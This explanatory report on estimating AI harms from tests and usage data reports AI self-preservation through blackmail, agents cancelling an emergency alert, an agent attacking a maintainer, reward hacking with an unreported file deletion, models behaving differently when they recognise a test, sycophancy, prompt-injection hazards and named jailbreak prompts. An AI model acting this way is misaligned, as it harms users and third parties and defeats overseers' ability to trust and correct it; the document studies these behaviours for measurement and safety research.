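# Estimating how often AI systems cause harm in real use, from laboratory tests and usage data

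## From a failed test to a harm in the world: the quantities involved

Companies that build AI systems test them before release, and government institutes and university researchers also run tests. In a safety test, they put the system in chosen situations, often a few hundred, and use a fixed rule to decide which responses count as wrong. The system's test failure rate is the share of these situations in which its response counts as wrong.

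That figure describes behaviour in situations that the testers picked. Anyone who has to act on it also wants to know how many people the system will hurt once the public is using it, and what those injuries and losses will cost. Developers ask this before releasing a model, regulators when choosing which problems to pursue first, and insurers when setting a price. There is the same gap between laboratory results and real-world harm for drugs and industrial machines, and much of the vocabulary of the AI methods comes from epidemiology and much of the arithmetic from safety engineering.

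### The chain

The estimate is a multiplication:

> expected harms = uses × share of uses that present the risky situation × failure rate in that situation × chance that a failure causes harm

Uses are counted over a stated period in any countable unit of activity, such as messages, conversations, tasks or miles. Prevalence is the share of real use that falls in a given category, in this case the uses that present the risky situation. Multiplying uses by prevalence gives the exposure, which is the number of opportunities for this particular failure. Multiplying expected harms by average severity, the size of a harm once it happens, gives the expected loss, in money or another stated measure. This calculation puts numbers on the usual engineering notion of risk. The international safety guide ISO/IEC Guide 51, which *Sources of Risk of AI Systems* adopts, defines risk as the probability of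 harm combined with its severity.

In this invented example, a chatbot holds 10 million conversations a month. In 1 of every 2,000, the user asks whether two medicines are safe to take together. On a test of such questions, the chatbot gives a dangerously wrong answer 4% of the time. One wrong answer in 50 leads to an injury. In the other 49 cases, the user checks with a pharmacist, never takes the pills, or takes them without being injured. In a pharmacy chain's app with the same model and the same traffic, the question comes up in 1 conversation in 20.

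| Invented figures, per month | General chatbot | Pharmacy app |
|---|---|---|
| Conversations | 10,000,000 | 10,000,000 |
| Share that present the situation | 1 in 2,000 | 1 in 20 |
| Exposure | 5,000 | 500,000 |
| Failure rate | 4% | 4% |
| Failures | 200 | 20,000 |
| Chance that a failure does harm | 1 in 50 | 1 in 50 |
| Expected harms | 4 | 400 |

A tester would report a 4% failure rate for both products. Even if the developer cut the app's failure rate to 0.4%, the app would still cause ten times as much harm as the unimproved chatbot. At an average cost of $5,000 per injury, the expected loss, meaning the average over many such months, is $20,000 a month for the chatbot and $2 million for the app. If injuries occur independently, a month with one injury or eight would not be unusual when the expected number is four.

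The multiplication is exact only if each factor applies to the cases left by the factors before it. The failure rate must be for the kind of question that the prevalence counts, and the chance of harm must be for the kind of wrong answer that the test found. *R-BED* (Srivastava, 2026), a framework for deciding whether to authorise an AI system, requires one fixed route from failure to harm, one unit of exposure and one period throughout. Real data seldom meet these conditions. Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026), in *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?*, set out such a calculation for copyright lawsuits. They had a failure rate for jailbreaks (prompts written to get round a model's safeguards) that ask for copyrighted text, but no figure for how often users send such prompts. Instead, they used the share of user interactions that are jailbreaks of any kind, about 1%. They noted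 that this could make the estimate too high or too low, because many jailbreaks ask for something else and some people request copyrighted text without a jailbreak.

### Failure and harm

A failure is an output or action that is wrong under a fixed rule, whether or not it hurts anyone. A harm is an actual injury or loss, to a person, a firm or the public, that follows from a failure. Medical-device engineering already distinguishes the two. Haimerl and Reich (2025), in *Risk-based evaluation of machine learning-based classification methods used for medical devices*, base their analysis on ISO 14971, the risk-management standard for such devices. In their example, a screening program that misses a cancer creates a hazardous situation. Whether harm follows depends on how the disease develops and on whether a later test or treatment makes up for the miss. The probability of harm is therefore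 p₁ × p₂, where p₁ is the probability of the error and p₂ is the probability that the error leads to harm.

The separation matters because a company can lower p₂ without changing the model. If a pharmacist's check stops three-quarters of the chatbot's wrong answers before anyone acts on them, harms fall from 4 a month to 1, the same drop as if the failure rate fell from 4% to 1%. Srivastava and Sah (2026), in *Quantifying Automation Risk in High-Automation AI Systems*, call the probability of failure "technical risk" and the chance that a failure becomes a harm "deployment risk". They argue that companies spend too much on reducing technical risk and too little on reducing deployment risk, though they support this with theory and illustrations rather than data.

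Their formula assumes that harm requires a failure. Srivastava rightly drops this assumption in *R-BED*, since a system can do damage while meeting every rule its makers set, and people can misuse one that works perfectly. An answer about lethal doses may pass every test of accuracy and still help someone take an overdose. The formula leaves out such harms, however well the failure rate is measured. For misuse, *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) multiplies the number of attempts a year by the chance that an attempt succeeds and by the harm each success does. But as Srivastava points out, the number of attempts depends on the system and its safeguards. Attackers may well try more often once they find a method that works, whereas a chatbot's bad answers about medicines do not lead more users to ask about them.

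Some of the harm in the chain would have happened without AI. A person who gets a wrong answer from a chatbot might have found the same wrong answer on a website. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* therefore subtracts the harm expected without AI. Srivastava also asks for a stated baseline, and notes that the difference can be negative where the system prevents more loss than it causes. Estimating the baseline requires a base rate, which is the frequency of an event in a relevant population before considering the particulars of the case. Here it might be how often people who combine medicines without asking a chatbot come to harm. A base rate can also stand in for a factor that nobody has measured, though the choice of population is then open to dispute.

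### Who knows which factor

Testers know the failure rate on their own test, but they know little about prevalence, meaning how often the risky situation comes up in real use. This is because they deliberately fill the test with that situation, which would be almost absent from a random sample of ordinary conversations. Developers of medical software do the same. *Normalized risk-based evaluation of machine learning–based classification models* (Wiggerthale, Haimerl and Reich, 2026) explains that developers aim for equal numbers of sick and healthy cases even where well under 1% of the people screened have the disease. This is good practice, but the number of errors on the test set needs rescaling before anyone can use it to estimate errors in a clinic.

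The developer, or the deployer (the company that runs the model inside a product), has records of the number of uses and the share that present the situation. Lin, Guo and colleagues (2026) point out in *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* that whoever has the best data on exposure may also have a stake in the answer, while independent evaluators often cannot get the data.

The probability that a failure causes harm is usually the least reliable estimate in the chain, because the evidence for it is scattered. A deployer knows whether an employee approves the system's actions before they take effect, but rarely learns what users do after a session ends. Hospitals, banks and courts see some of the consequences, often without knowing that a chatbot was involved.

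Insurers learn about severity from claims, and courts learn about it from damages awards. The formula should use the ordinary average loss, which a few enormous losses can dominate. Yu and colleagues used $31,591, the centre on a logarithmic scale of 202 awards of statutory damages in US copyright cases, which fairly represents a typical award. But the awards vary so widely that, if they follow a log-normal distribution (one in which the logarithms form a bell curve), their ordinary average is about thirteen times higher, and so is the expected loss. Other harms have no agreed dollar value. Srivastava leaves those out of the sum and assesses them separately, which is more honest than inventing a value but gives the decision-maker two kinds of result to weigh.

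### Counts, rates and denominators

Epidemiologists distinguish prevalence from incidence. *Summary of Epidemiologic Measures of Occurrence* (Ricchetti-Masterson, Lopes and Yeatts, 2013) defines prevalence as the proportion of people living with a condition, and incidence as a measure of those who newly develop it over a period. For AI systems, incidence is the number of new failures or harms per unit of exposure or in a stated period. The number can't be interpreted without that unit or period.

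The number of harms per month depends on how much a system is used as well as how often it fails. Suppose the invented chatbot, which causes 4 harms a month, doubles its traffic while an update cuts its failure rate from 4% to 3%. Harms rise to 6 a month, even though the risk per conversation has fallen by a quarter. Counts of reported incidents are even harder to interpret because they also depend on people's willingness to report, as *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) emphasises.

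Turning a count into a rate requires choosing a denominator, and the choice can change how two systems compare. Per 1,000 questions about medicines, the chatbot and the pharmacy app each cause 0.8 injuries. Per million conversations, the chatbot causes 0.4 and the app 40. Both comparisons are correct. The first helps someone choose between two models to answer medical questions, and the second helps someone worried about a product's total effect. Lin and colleagues treat exposure as part of what an evaluation sets out to measure, so a count without a denominator doesn't fully specify the question.

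Rates per message and rates per user are especially easy to confuse. Suppose the chatbot's 10 million conversations come from a million users, each conversation has ten messages, and each question about medicines takes up one message. The 5,000 questions about medicines then make up 1 message in 20,000 and appear in 1 conversation in 2,000. The share of users who ask them depends on how the questions are distributed. If they are scattered at random, about 1 user in 200 asks one in a given month. If they all come from 250 chronically ill people who ask twenty times each, the share is 1 user in 4,000. The expected number of wrong answers is 200 in both cases, but in the concentrated case more than half of the 250 patients receive at least one, assuming that errors are independent. Mengesha and colleagues faced a similar problem when they converted a published share of weekly users into a number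 of conversations, because one user may hold several conversations and a conversation that continues into the next week may be counted twice.

A percentage can also be calculated over the wrong population. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026) classifies 1,331 publicly reported incidents involving children and AI. It uses "prevalence" to mean how often a category appears in that collection, and explicitly not how often it occurs in children's interactions with AI. A category that makes up a third of such a collection might be common in real use, or newspapers might just be more likely to report it.

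### How uncertainty multiplies

Company records may give the number of uses almost exactly. Suppose that each of the other three estimates in the invented example (the prevalence, the failure rate in use and the chance of harm) could be too high or too low by a factor of three. If all three are too low by that much, the errors multiply to 3 × 3 × 3 = 27, and the true figure is 108 harms a month instead of 4. If all three are too high by that much, the chatbot injures one person about every seven months.

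Three large errors in the same direction are unlikely if the errors are independent. Mengesha and colleagues treat each rough quantity as log-normal and give it an uncertainty factor u, such that the true value lies between the estimate divided by u and the estimate times u with 95% probability. For independent factors, the combined uncertainty follows from adding the squares of the logarithms:

> ln u(combined) = √[(ln u₁)² + (ln u₂)² + (ln u₃)²]

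Three quantities, each uncertain by a factor of 3, give a combined uncertainty of a factor of about 6.7, so the range runs from 0.6 to 27 harms a month. If severity is also uncertain by a factor of 3, the combined factor for the expected loss rises to 9. The range extends further above the middle estimate of 4 than below it, which raises the mean to about 6.4 harms a month.

The errors in these factors may not be independent. Defining the risky situation too broadly raises the prevalence but lowers the failure rate, because it lets in easy cases. These two errors partly cancel if the test and the usage count share the definition. But someone who wants a low estimate can underestimate every factor slightly, and then the errors compound as in the worst case.

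Because the squares add, the most uncertain quantity largely determines the combined uncertainty. If the chance of harm is uncertain by a factor of 10, and the prevalence and the failure rate by a factor of 1.5 each, the combined estimate is uncertain by a factor of 10.7. Knowing the prevalence and the failure rate exactly would reduce that only to 10, so a developer who responds to a loose estimate by running a larger test may be spending money in the wrong place.

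How much error is tolerable depends on the decision. A developer considering a release may need to know only whether the top of the range stays below a limit fixed in advance, or how the total changes with the form of release. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* accounts for the form of release with a multiplier, which is 1 for access through a public API, lower for restricted access, and possibly higher than 1 for open weights, because anyone can copy the model and remove its safeguards. A regulator deciding which of two problems to tackle first needs the ratio of their harms, and errors common to both estimates cancel out. As long as the failure rate and chance of harm are the same for both products, the pharmacy app does a hundred times as much harm as the chatbot, whatever those two values are. An insurer has the hardest task because a premium is based on the expected loss itself, so an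 estimate that is seven times too low makes the premium about seven times too low.

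## Why the failure rate in a test differs from the rate in use

The invented chatbot's 4% failure rate came from a test, and the calculation assumed that the chatbot would fail as often with real users. But testers choose the questions, the surroundings and the number of attempts, and each choice can raise or lower the rate.

Published results seldom contain enough detail to correct for these choices. Yu and colleagues reviewed 210 safety benchmarks, which are standard sets of test cases with a scoring rule. In 166 of them (79%), the main or only result is the proportion of cases passed or failed, typically without a margin of error. Some benchmark papers call this proportion the probability of unsafe behaviour, although it describes only one set of prompts. Only 36 of the 210 benchmarks distinguish harms by severity.

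### Cases chosen because they are hard

Testers favour hard cases because a model passes nearly all the easy ones. Suppose that half of the chatbot's test questions concern unusual combinations of medicines, where it fails 7.9% of the time, and half concern common ones, where it fails 0.1% of the time. Together they give the 4%. If only 1 in 20 of the questions users ask is about an unusual combination, the failure rate in use is

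> 0.05 × 7.9% + 0.95 × 0.1% = 0.49%

and the expected harm falls from four injuries a month to about one every two months. Hard cases have pushed the estimate up by a factor of eight. Anyone with usage data could correct this if the testers published the two rates separately.

Choosing cases on which an earlier model failed also distorts comparisons between models. OpenAI's "Challenging Prompts" test consists of real user prompts that led earlier models to misbehave. Such a test concentrates on the old model's weak spots, so a new model with just as many weak spots elsewhere will look safer. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (OpenAI, June 2026), Williams, Sheahan and colleagues compared the test's predictions with the rates of misbehaviour after release. The test correctly predicted the direction of change in 7 of the 13 cases where the rate of a misbehaviour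 changed by a factor of 1.5 or more, which is about as well as random guessing would do.

### Scenarios that close off the harmless options

In June 2025, Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, published a study of whether AI agents (models that act through tools such as email) would harm their own company to reach a goal or avoid replacement. Anthropic calls this behavior agentic misalignment. *Leading AI models show up to 96% blackmail rate* (Nolan, 2025) describes how the researchers gave 16 models from several developers access to the email of a fictional company. In the best-known scenario, the emails showed that the company was about to replace the model and that the person behind the decision was having an affair. The model could accept its replacement or threaten to expose the affair.

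Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash chose blackmail in 96% of runs, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and xAI's Grok 3 Beta in 80%, and DeepSeek-R1 in 79%. Three other models chose it far less often in adapted versions of the scenario, although press reports often gave 79% as the lowest rate. iAfrica reports 12% for Meta's Llama 4 Maverick, 9% for OpenAI's o3 and 1% for its o4-mini. The researchers had left o3 and o4-mini out of the main comparison because these models misread the original prompts.

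The researchers wrote that they got these rates by forcing the models into "binary choices between failure and harm", and that real deployments usually offer other options, such as raising the problem with a user. They told VentureBeat that they had not seen such behaviour in real deployments. In a more extreme scenario, which Anthropic called "extremely contrived", most models cancelled an emergency alert and left an executive to die.

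Closing off the harmless options raises the estimate, probably by a lot. The 96% blackmail rate applies when an agent has unsupervised access to email, learns it will be replaced, holds damaging information about the person responsible and sees no other way to prevent the replacement. The rate could be used to estimate harm in real use if someone counted how often all these conditions occur together. Multiplying it by the number of companies that let agents read email would give a meaningless result. The rate also depends on details of the set-up. Adding explicit instructions not to endanger people or use personal affairs as leverage reduced it from 96% to 37%.

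Something similar has since happened outside a laboratory. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up by some of the same researchers, describes an autonomous agent that offered code to matplotlib, a software library for drawing charts. After a maintainer rejected the code, the agent published a personal attack on him to make him change his mind, though it could have accepted the decision. The rate in use is therefore above zero, but one case is not enough to estimate it without a count of comparable situations.

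Attempts to repeat the study now find much less blackmail. *Narration-of-Thought* (2026), which tests a method of prompting models to reason about ethics, repeats the blackmail scenario and one about corporate espionage. Every model clearly refused in the espionage scenario. In the blackmail scenario, most answers were refusals, some of which were cut off when the model ran out of space. The paper concludes that a real test would need harder and less public scenarios. Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why* (May 2026) reports that no Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has blackmailed anyone in the original test.

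That result partly reflects better training, but a model's test score can also improve more than its behavior in use. Anthropic found that training on prompts very similar to the test cut the blackmail rate but did not improve results on a separate assessment that the training had not targeted. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which had this kind of training, had a blackmail rate near zero, but it still misbehaved much more often than later models in situations unlike those it had trained on. A well-known test can therefore overstate the risk at first and understate it once models have been trained on similar prompts.

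### Tests that the model recognises as tests

Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that it is being tested, which may change how it behaves. The blackmail study found early evidence of this effect. When the researchers had Claude judge whether the scenario was real, it blackmailed in 55.1% of the runs it judged real and 6.5% of the runs it judged to be a test. This evidence is weaker than it looks because Claude sorted the runs itself, and cautious reasoning might have led it both to suspect a test and to decide against blackmail.

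An experiment that directly changes a model's awareness of being tested is better evidence. According to Lynch and colleagues, when researchers suppressed the patterns inside Claude Sonnet 4.5 that represent this awareness, its blackmail rate in the original scenario rose from 0% to about 7%. Unless the suppression also disturbed something else, the 0% rate was partly due to the model recognising the test.

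Williams and colleagues measured how common such recognition is in OpenAI's GPT-5.2. A separate copy of the model read each transcript and classified it as real use or a test. One monitor searched the model's written reasoning for statements that it was in an alignment test, which checks whether a model behaves as its developers intend. Another looked for "metagaming", or reasoning about the oversight process.

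| GPT-5.2 transcripts | Detector says "test" | Reasoning mentions an alignment test | Metagaming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real ChatGPT conversations | 5.38% | 0.018% | 0.12% |
| Tests for scheming (covertly working against developers) | 99.99% | 26.80% | 61.87% |
| Tests for gaming the scoring | 100% | 1.20% | 76.03% |
| Four tests of ability | 98.9–100% | 0% | 0.84–29.06% |

The first column shows that nearly every test transcript contains enough clues to identify it as a test, but not whether the model used those clues while it was working. A model may well identify a mathematics problem as an exam question and still solve it exactly as it would for a student. The detector relied mostly on obvious formatting features, such as exam-style questions or requests for a file called solution.py. It also misclassified some real conversations as tests, largely because users were trying out the model's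 abilities or asking for help with schoolwork.

Verbalised awareness, in the second column, is better evidence of what the model was doing at the time. It is much rarer, but it appeared about 1,500 times as often in the scheming tests as in real conversations. However, a model can recognise a test without writing that it has, or mention the test and still act as it would have otherwise. The monitors judged that awareness influenced the model's decisions more often in alignment tests than in replayed real conversations. That is still a judgement about the model's reasoning, and none of these figures measures how often the model would have failed without the awareness.

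Evaluation awareness also may not lower the estimated failure rate for every model. In one of Lynch and colleagues' scenarios, Gemini 3.1 Pro secretly interfered with an experiment in 7 of the 12 runs in which it remarked that it might be in a test, and in 4 of the 8 in which it made no such remark. There were few runs, but there is no sign in them that suspicion improved the model's behaviour. Evaluation awareness most likely lowers the estimate for misconduct that a model has learned to avoid when someone is checking, but nobody has a general figure for how much.

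### Missing safeguards, tools and hazards

Benjamin Wright, one of the researchers on the blackmail study, told VentureBeat that the team had included neither human review of the agents' outputs nor automatic monitoring, and that both were well suited to preventing such harms. The estimate of harm in real use will be too high if the test omits safeguards that a real product would have. An analyst can count a monitor that stops half of all blackmail emails as halving either the failure rate or the chance that a failure causes harm, but counting it in both places would make the estimate half what it should be.

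Leaving tools out of a test tends to lower the estimated failure rate, since a model can't misuse a tool it doesn't have. Simulating a tool imperfectly can also make the estimate wrong. For example, some versions of ChatGPT used their web browser as a calculator while behaving as if they had run a search. Williams and colleagues replayed conversations to predict how often GPT-5.4 would do this. They predicted 1.7 times per 100,000 replies, but the actual rate was 35.2. They attribute most of the error to differences between their simulated environment and the real one.

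Tests also tend to leave out complications that agents face in real use. In *Exploring the Hidden Cost of the World Around AI Agents* (September 2026), Lia and Dipta added up to four hazards to each of 618 tasks in a simulated set of everyday apps. One hazard was a message from someone other than the user asking for a change to the task, such as a different password from the one the user had picked. The others were an instruction hidden in a record the agent had to read, a request for a change in an app the task did not involve, and an error message that left it unclear whether an action had gone through. With all the hazards in place, the average success rate of 16 models fell from 69.5% to 31.3%. A test without such hazards therefore understates the failure rate wherever they occur in real use.

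Lia and Dipta also recorded whether the text of each hazard ever reached the agent, which few tests record. The rates below are averages over the 16 models, in runs with all the hazards present.

| Hazard | Agent read it | Agent acted on it, all runs | Agent acted on it, runs where it read it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Message from someone without authority | 77.4% | 37.1% | 46.2% |
| Instruction hidden in a record | 56.0% | 10.2% | 19.5% |
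| Request involving an app outside the task | 64.7% | 18.0% | 23.9% |

An agent that never opens a malicious message gets the same score as one that reads it and ignores it. This is why the failure rate for hidden instructions is 10.2% over all runs but 19.5% among runs in which the agent saw the instruction. The right rate for the chain is 10.2% if exposure in the usage data means tasks with a hidden instruction somewhere in the records, and 19.5% if it means hidden instructions that agents read. For 1,000 instructions read, the correct estimate is 195 failures. Using 10.2% would give 102, because that rate adjusts for unread instructions, which the count already excludes.

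Even the reading rates depend partly on the test's design. For most tasks, the researchers added a sentence telling the agent to go through the user's texts or emails, which contained the hazards. An agent without that instruction would probably encounter fewer hazards. More capable agents also encountered more hazards, so a weak agent can score well by failing to find the message.

### One attempt against many

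Many tests put each case to the model once or a few times, but someone who wants a forbidden answer can keep trying. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, the chance of at least one success in k attempts is

> 1 − (1 − p)^k

An attack that succeeds in 20% of attempts has an 89% chance of succeeding at least once in ten independent attempts. The Decoder's *Every leading AI agent failed at least one security test* describes a 2025 competition to attack AI agents, in which a single query got the agents to break their rules in 20% to 60% of cases, and ten queries did so in nearly all cases.

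The formula is only a guide, because real attempts are not independent. Attackers learn from each refusal, which raises their chances, but a model that refuses a certain request every time will not comply on the fiftieth try. Measuring repeated attempts directly is safer. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* reports tests published in December 2026 by Gray Swan, an AI security company, in which between 2.3% and 94.3% of attacks through hidden instructions succeeded within 15 attempts, depending on the model. A single-attempt test understates the danger per determined attacker. It may still give the right rate per message, and it is the appropriate test for people who ask about their medicines once.

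The same arithmetic applies to long conversations. A model that fails in 1% of its replies has a 39% chance of failing at least once in 50 replies, if the failures are independent. Behaviour can also change as a conversation goes on. In one of Lynch and colleagues' simulations, GPT-5.5 helped a company founder send investors a misleading notice and then disguise a payment to himself. It refused only when he asked it to rewrite the minutes of a board meeting. A test containing only that last request would have recorded the refusal but missed the earlier help.

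It is unclear how much short tests understate failures on average. Williams and colleagues simulated several further exchanges instead of one, and their estimates did not meaningfully improve. But they started from real conversations, which could already be long, so their result is weak evidence about tests that consist of a single question.

### Uses nobody foresaw

All these distortions concern failures that somebody thought to test for, but other failures can appear in use without anyone having tested for them. In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, and users soon complained that it agreed with almost anything. It encouraged people to stop taking their medication and endorsed conspiracy theories. This tendency to tell users what they want to hear is called sycophancy. OpenAI withdrew the update by 29 April, about a week after releasing it.

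Dai, Raji and colleagues (2025) point out in *Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation* that OpenAI had not identified the problem beforehand, partly because it is hard to anticipate all the ways people use a chatbot. The company noticed because so many users posted about the same thing on social media. Dai and colleagues note that social media is an unreliable way to detect problems because it favours those that make a good post. For example, a chatbot that gave slightly worse advice to people who sounded anxious might never attract attention.

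Failures that a test's designers did not foresee are left out of the estimate, however common they are, and this omission always lowers the total. A larger test of the same kind would not fix it. Yu and colleagues found that 170 of the 210 benchmarks they examined test only for risks the designers had defined in advance, and that just two were suited to finding entirely unexpected ones. Only 72 list the risks they leave out.

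### What a ranking of models can show

Many published tests are used mainly to compare models, and a comparison can still be right when errors in the test would make an estimate of frequency badly wrong. Gray Swan (2026) launched a public Frontier Hazard Tracker on 1 December 2026, with results for the leading models. One of its tests measures reward hacking, where an agent takes a shortcut that satisfies the scoring without doing the job properly. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes an agent that had to free up space in shared storage. It deleted a large file that another team was still using and did not report the deletion.

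The test has 25 scenarios in 11 simulated environments, with five repeats of each variant. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated least, at 0.8%, and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash cheated most, at 62.8%. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 cheated at a rate of 4.1%, with a margin of error from 1.2% to 7.8%. With margins that wide, small differences between models ranked next to each other could be due to chance, but the gap between the top and bottom of the ranking could not.

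How often an agent cheats in a week of work also depends on how many opportunities to cheat it meets, which these rates don't measure. According to Gray Swan's report, quoted in TechRadar's *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*, agents meet such opportunities "many times a day", which is plausible but not a measurement. If an agent met 20 a day, a 0.8% rate would mean roughly one act of cheating a week, and a 62.8% rate would mean 12 or 13 a day. If it met one a month, a 0.8% rate would mean cheating about once in ten years. These calculations assume that real opportunities are as tempting as those in Gray Swan's test.

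Other tests of cheating give quite different rates. IT Brew's *This AI safety org is tracking how each AI model ‘cheats’* reports on CheatBench, a test by the nonprofit Center for AI Safety. Claude Opus 5.5 had the best score, 11%, and the next-best model scored 39%. On Gray Swan's test, four OpenAI models beat Opus 5.5, though the two tests may not cover the same versions. The UK's AI Security Institute ran each model 475 times on cybersecurity tasks. According to The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*, GPT-5.4 cheated in 14.1% of those runs and Claude Opus 4.7 in 9.1%.

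Model rankings can also change with the surroundings. In Lia and Dipta's study, GPT-6 Astra came fifth on the tidy version of the tasks and first with all the hazards present, while Gemini 3.8 Flash dropped from joint third to eighth. A company choosing between two models can rely on a large gap in their test results if the test resembles its own work, but it can't assume that a model with half the test failure rate will cause half the harm.

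### The case for adversarial tests

A test on a random sample of ordinary use rarely includes the worst cases. Williams and colleagues, who favour testing on real conversations, point out that a catastrophic failure that happens once in 10 million conversations would probably not appear in a simulation of one million. They therefore want developers to keep running stress tests as well.

Finding a failure is also useful before anyone knows how common it is. After the blackmail results, Anthropic looked for the cause and concluded that its safety training had been almost entirely ordinary chat, with no examples of a model using tools. It then broadened the training. To study the failure, the researchers had to produce it reliably, so a contrived scenario with a 96% failure rate was more useful than a realistic one with a rate of 1 in 100,000.

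Adversarial tests are much less informative when a model passes than when it fails. Lynch and colleagues searched for scenarios in which particular models failed, then ran each scenario 20 times per model. They warn that this is enough to show that a failure recurs but not to rank models, and that a model's low failure rate may only mean that the search missed the version of the scenario in which that model would have failed. A model with no failures in 20 runs of a scenario could still have a true failure rate as high as 16% in that same scenario, by the method they use for their margins of error.

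## Measuring exposure: what usage data record and how they are used

Exposure has to be measured from records of real use, and the companies that run AI systems hold nearly all of them. A chatbot provider stores the text of each conversation along with the account, the time and any thumbs-up or thumbs-down from the user. A provider that sells access through an API, which lets other companies' software call a model, receives each request with its instructions and the conversation so far. The company using the API, called the deployer, often knows more, such as which requests came from the same customer. Some of this data is telemetry, which is recorded automatically as a system is used and includes calls, tool actions and triggered safeguards. Insurers are also interested in telemetry.

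These records make it easy to count uses, but counting the uses that present a risky situation is harder because it depends on what people wrote. The provider of the invented chatbot would have to find 5,000 questions about combining medicines among 10 million conversations. Its staff could not read nearly that many conversations, and many users would not want staff reading theirs.

### Sorting conversations without reading them

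Another model usually does the sorting. *Clio* (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024) describes the tool Anthropic built for this, now called Anthropic Insights (Anthropic, 2026). The tool takes a random sample of conversations, and a Claude model answers a fixed set of questions about each one, such as what task the user wants done. The tool tallies the answers to multiple-choice questions. For open-ended questions, it turns each answer into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, groups answers with similar numbers into clusters, and has a model write a title and description for each cluster. Analysts see only the descriptions and the size of each cluster. In 2024, a run on 100,000 conversations cost about $49.

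The tool protects privacy in four steps. The model leaves out private details when it answers the questions, and again when it describes the clusters. The tool drops any cluster with too few accounts or conversations. Finally, a model reads the remaining descriptions and removes those that still contain private information. Tamkin and colleagues acknowledge that these steps do not formally guarantee privacy, and *CLIOPATRA* (2026) is about extracting private information from summaries of this kind.

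To check Clio's accuracy, Tamkin and colleagues generated 19,476 artificial conversations on known topics. Clio put 94% of them in the right category, compared with 5% for random guessing. This is good evidence that Clio can measure how much of the traffic is coding or essay writing, but weak evidence that it can measure rare kinds of harm, because even a small percentage of errors can outnumber the real cases.

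The privacy rules also limit what the tool can find. *CLIOPATRA* gives 50 conversations as an example of a minimum cluster size. With that minimum, a sample of 250,000 conversations can't reveal any category rarer than 1 in 5,000. The invented chatbot's questions about medicines would just meet the minimum, but a situation that arises once in 100,000 conversations would not appear in the results, however serious it was.

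The wording of the questions also affects the results. Anthropic's *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026) warns that a model asked to find a problem will find one in every conversation unless it has the option to answer "nothing notable". The resulting clusters overstate how often problems occur. Anthropic also discloses that its instructions slightly favour clusters that clearly describe harmful behaviour, which can make the descriptions sound worse than the conversations were. In one outside study that used the tool, Anthropic deleted all the results for one question because it strongly suspected that bad phrasing had made them misleading. Analysts normally catch such mistakes by reading some of the underlying cases, but the tool is designed to prevent this.

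### Choosing the unit

Mengesha and colleagues propose defining the unit by filling in the blanks in a question: "Among [subjects] with [an opportunity for harm], how many [events] occur per [period]?" For the chatbot, the question could be "Among conversations in which a user asks about combining medicines, how many lead to an injury per month?"

Counting users instead of messages can reverse a ranking, as it does in *WildChat*, a public collection of chatbot conversations. Zhao, Ren and colleagues (2024) built it by offering free access to OpenAI's models from April 2023 to May 2024 to anyone who agreed to have their conversations published. They collected about 1.04 million conversations, containing 2.64 million user messages, from about 205,000 internet addresses. Researchers use the collection to estimate prevalence and to replay conversations with newer models. Its most frequent jailbreak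 prompt, "Narotica", occurs 3,903 times but came from only 211 users. "Do Anything Now" occurs 2,337 times but came from 531 users, two and a half times as many.

Estimates that combine several figures can easily mix units. To estimate copyright lawsuits, Yu and colleagues added up the occurrences of WildChat's seven most prominent jailbreak prompts, 9,845 in all, and divided by the number of conversations to get about 1%. They then multiplied this share by a number of queries, assuming ten per user per day. If a query is a single message, the occurrences should instead be divided by WildChat's 2.64 million messages, which gives 0.37%. This change alone would cut the estimated liability by almost two-thirds.

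Agents make the choice of unit harder, because one user request can set off hundreds of actions. A tool call is a single use of a tool, such as running a command or sending an email. Suppose a provider handles 10 coding sessions of 200 tool calls each and 90 customer-service sessions of 5 tool calls each. Coding then makes up 10% of sessions but 82% of tool calls. A sample of tool calls suits estimates of failures per action, but it would badly understate how many of the provider's customers run a service desk.

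Rates per person are the hardest to estimate from a sample of conversations or sessions. In one study, Anthropic sampled about 400,000 sessions of its coding agent, Claude Code, from about 235,000 people over roughly six months, an average of 1.7 sessions each. But users spend an average of 20 hours a week on the tool, so the sample must have missed many sessions for most of them. If one in a hundred of a person's sessions went badly, the sample would probably include none of the bad ones. To estimate how many people experience a failure at least once, the provider has to sample accounts and follow each one over time.

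### A count of harmful patterns in live traffic

In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) used Clio to look for conversations that could lead users to form false beliefs, adopt the model's moral judgements, or act against their own values. They call this disempowerment potential. Their sample was 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude from 12 to 19 December 2025. Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, first discarded irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical work. Claude Opus 4.5 then rated the rest on a scale from "none" to "severe", and checked those rated moderate or severe for signs that the user had been affected.

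| What the model found | Share of conversations | Per million |
|---|---|---|
| Severe vulnerability of the user, such as an acute crisis | about 1 in 300 | about 3,300 |
| Severe potential to distort beliefs | 0.076% | 760 |
| Signs that a user had adopted a distorted belief | 0.048% | 480 |
| Signs that a user had taken an action against their own values | 0.018% | 180 |

The severe category for beliefs includes, for example, a model confirming a user's delusion that the government is plotting against them. In the chain, this counts as a failure, and the last two rows come closer to harm. Some users ended relationships or confronted supposed conspirators, and others sent messages that Claude had drafted and immediately regretted it. Sharma and colleagues consider these two rates lower bounds, because a person who acts on bad advice may never return to the conversation to mention it, and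 many of those affected still held the distorted belief.

User complaints would not have produced these numbers. In a separate set of user-rated conversations, those with moderate or severe potential received more thumbs-up than average. In the same set, the problem grew between late 2024 and late 2025, but users who leave ratings are not a random sample, and their mix may have changed. Sharma and colleagues rightly don't attribute the increase to any particular model.

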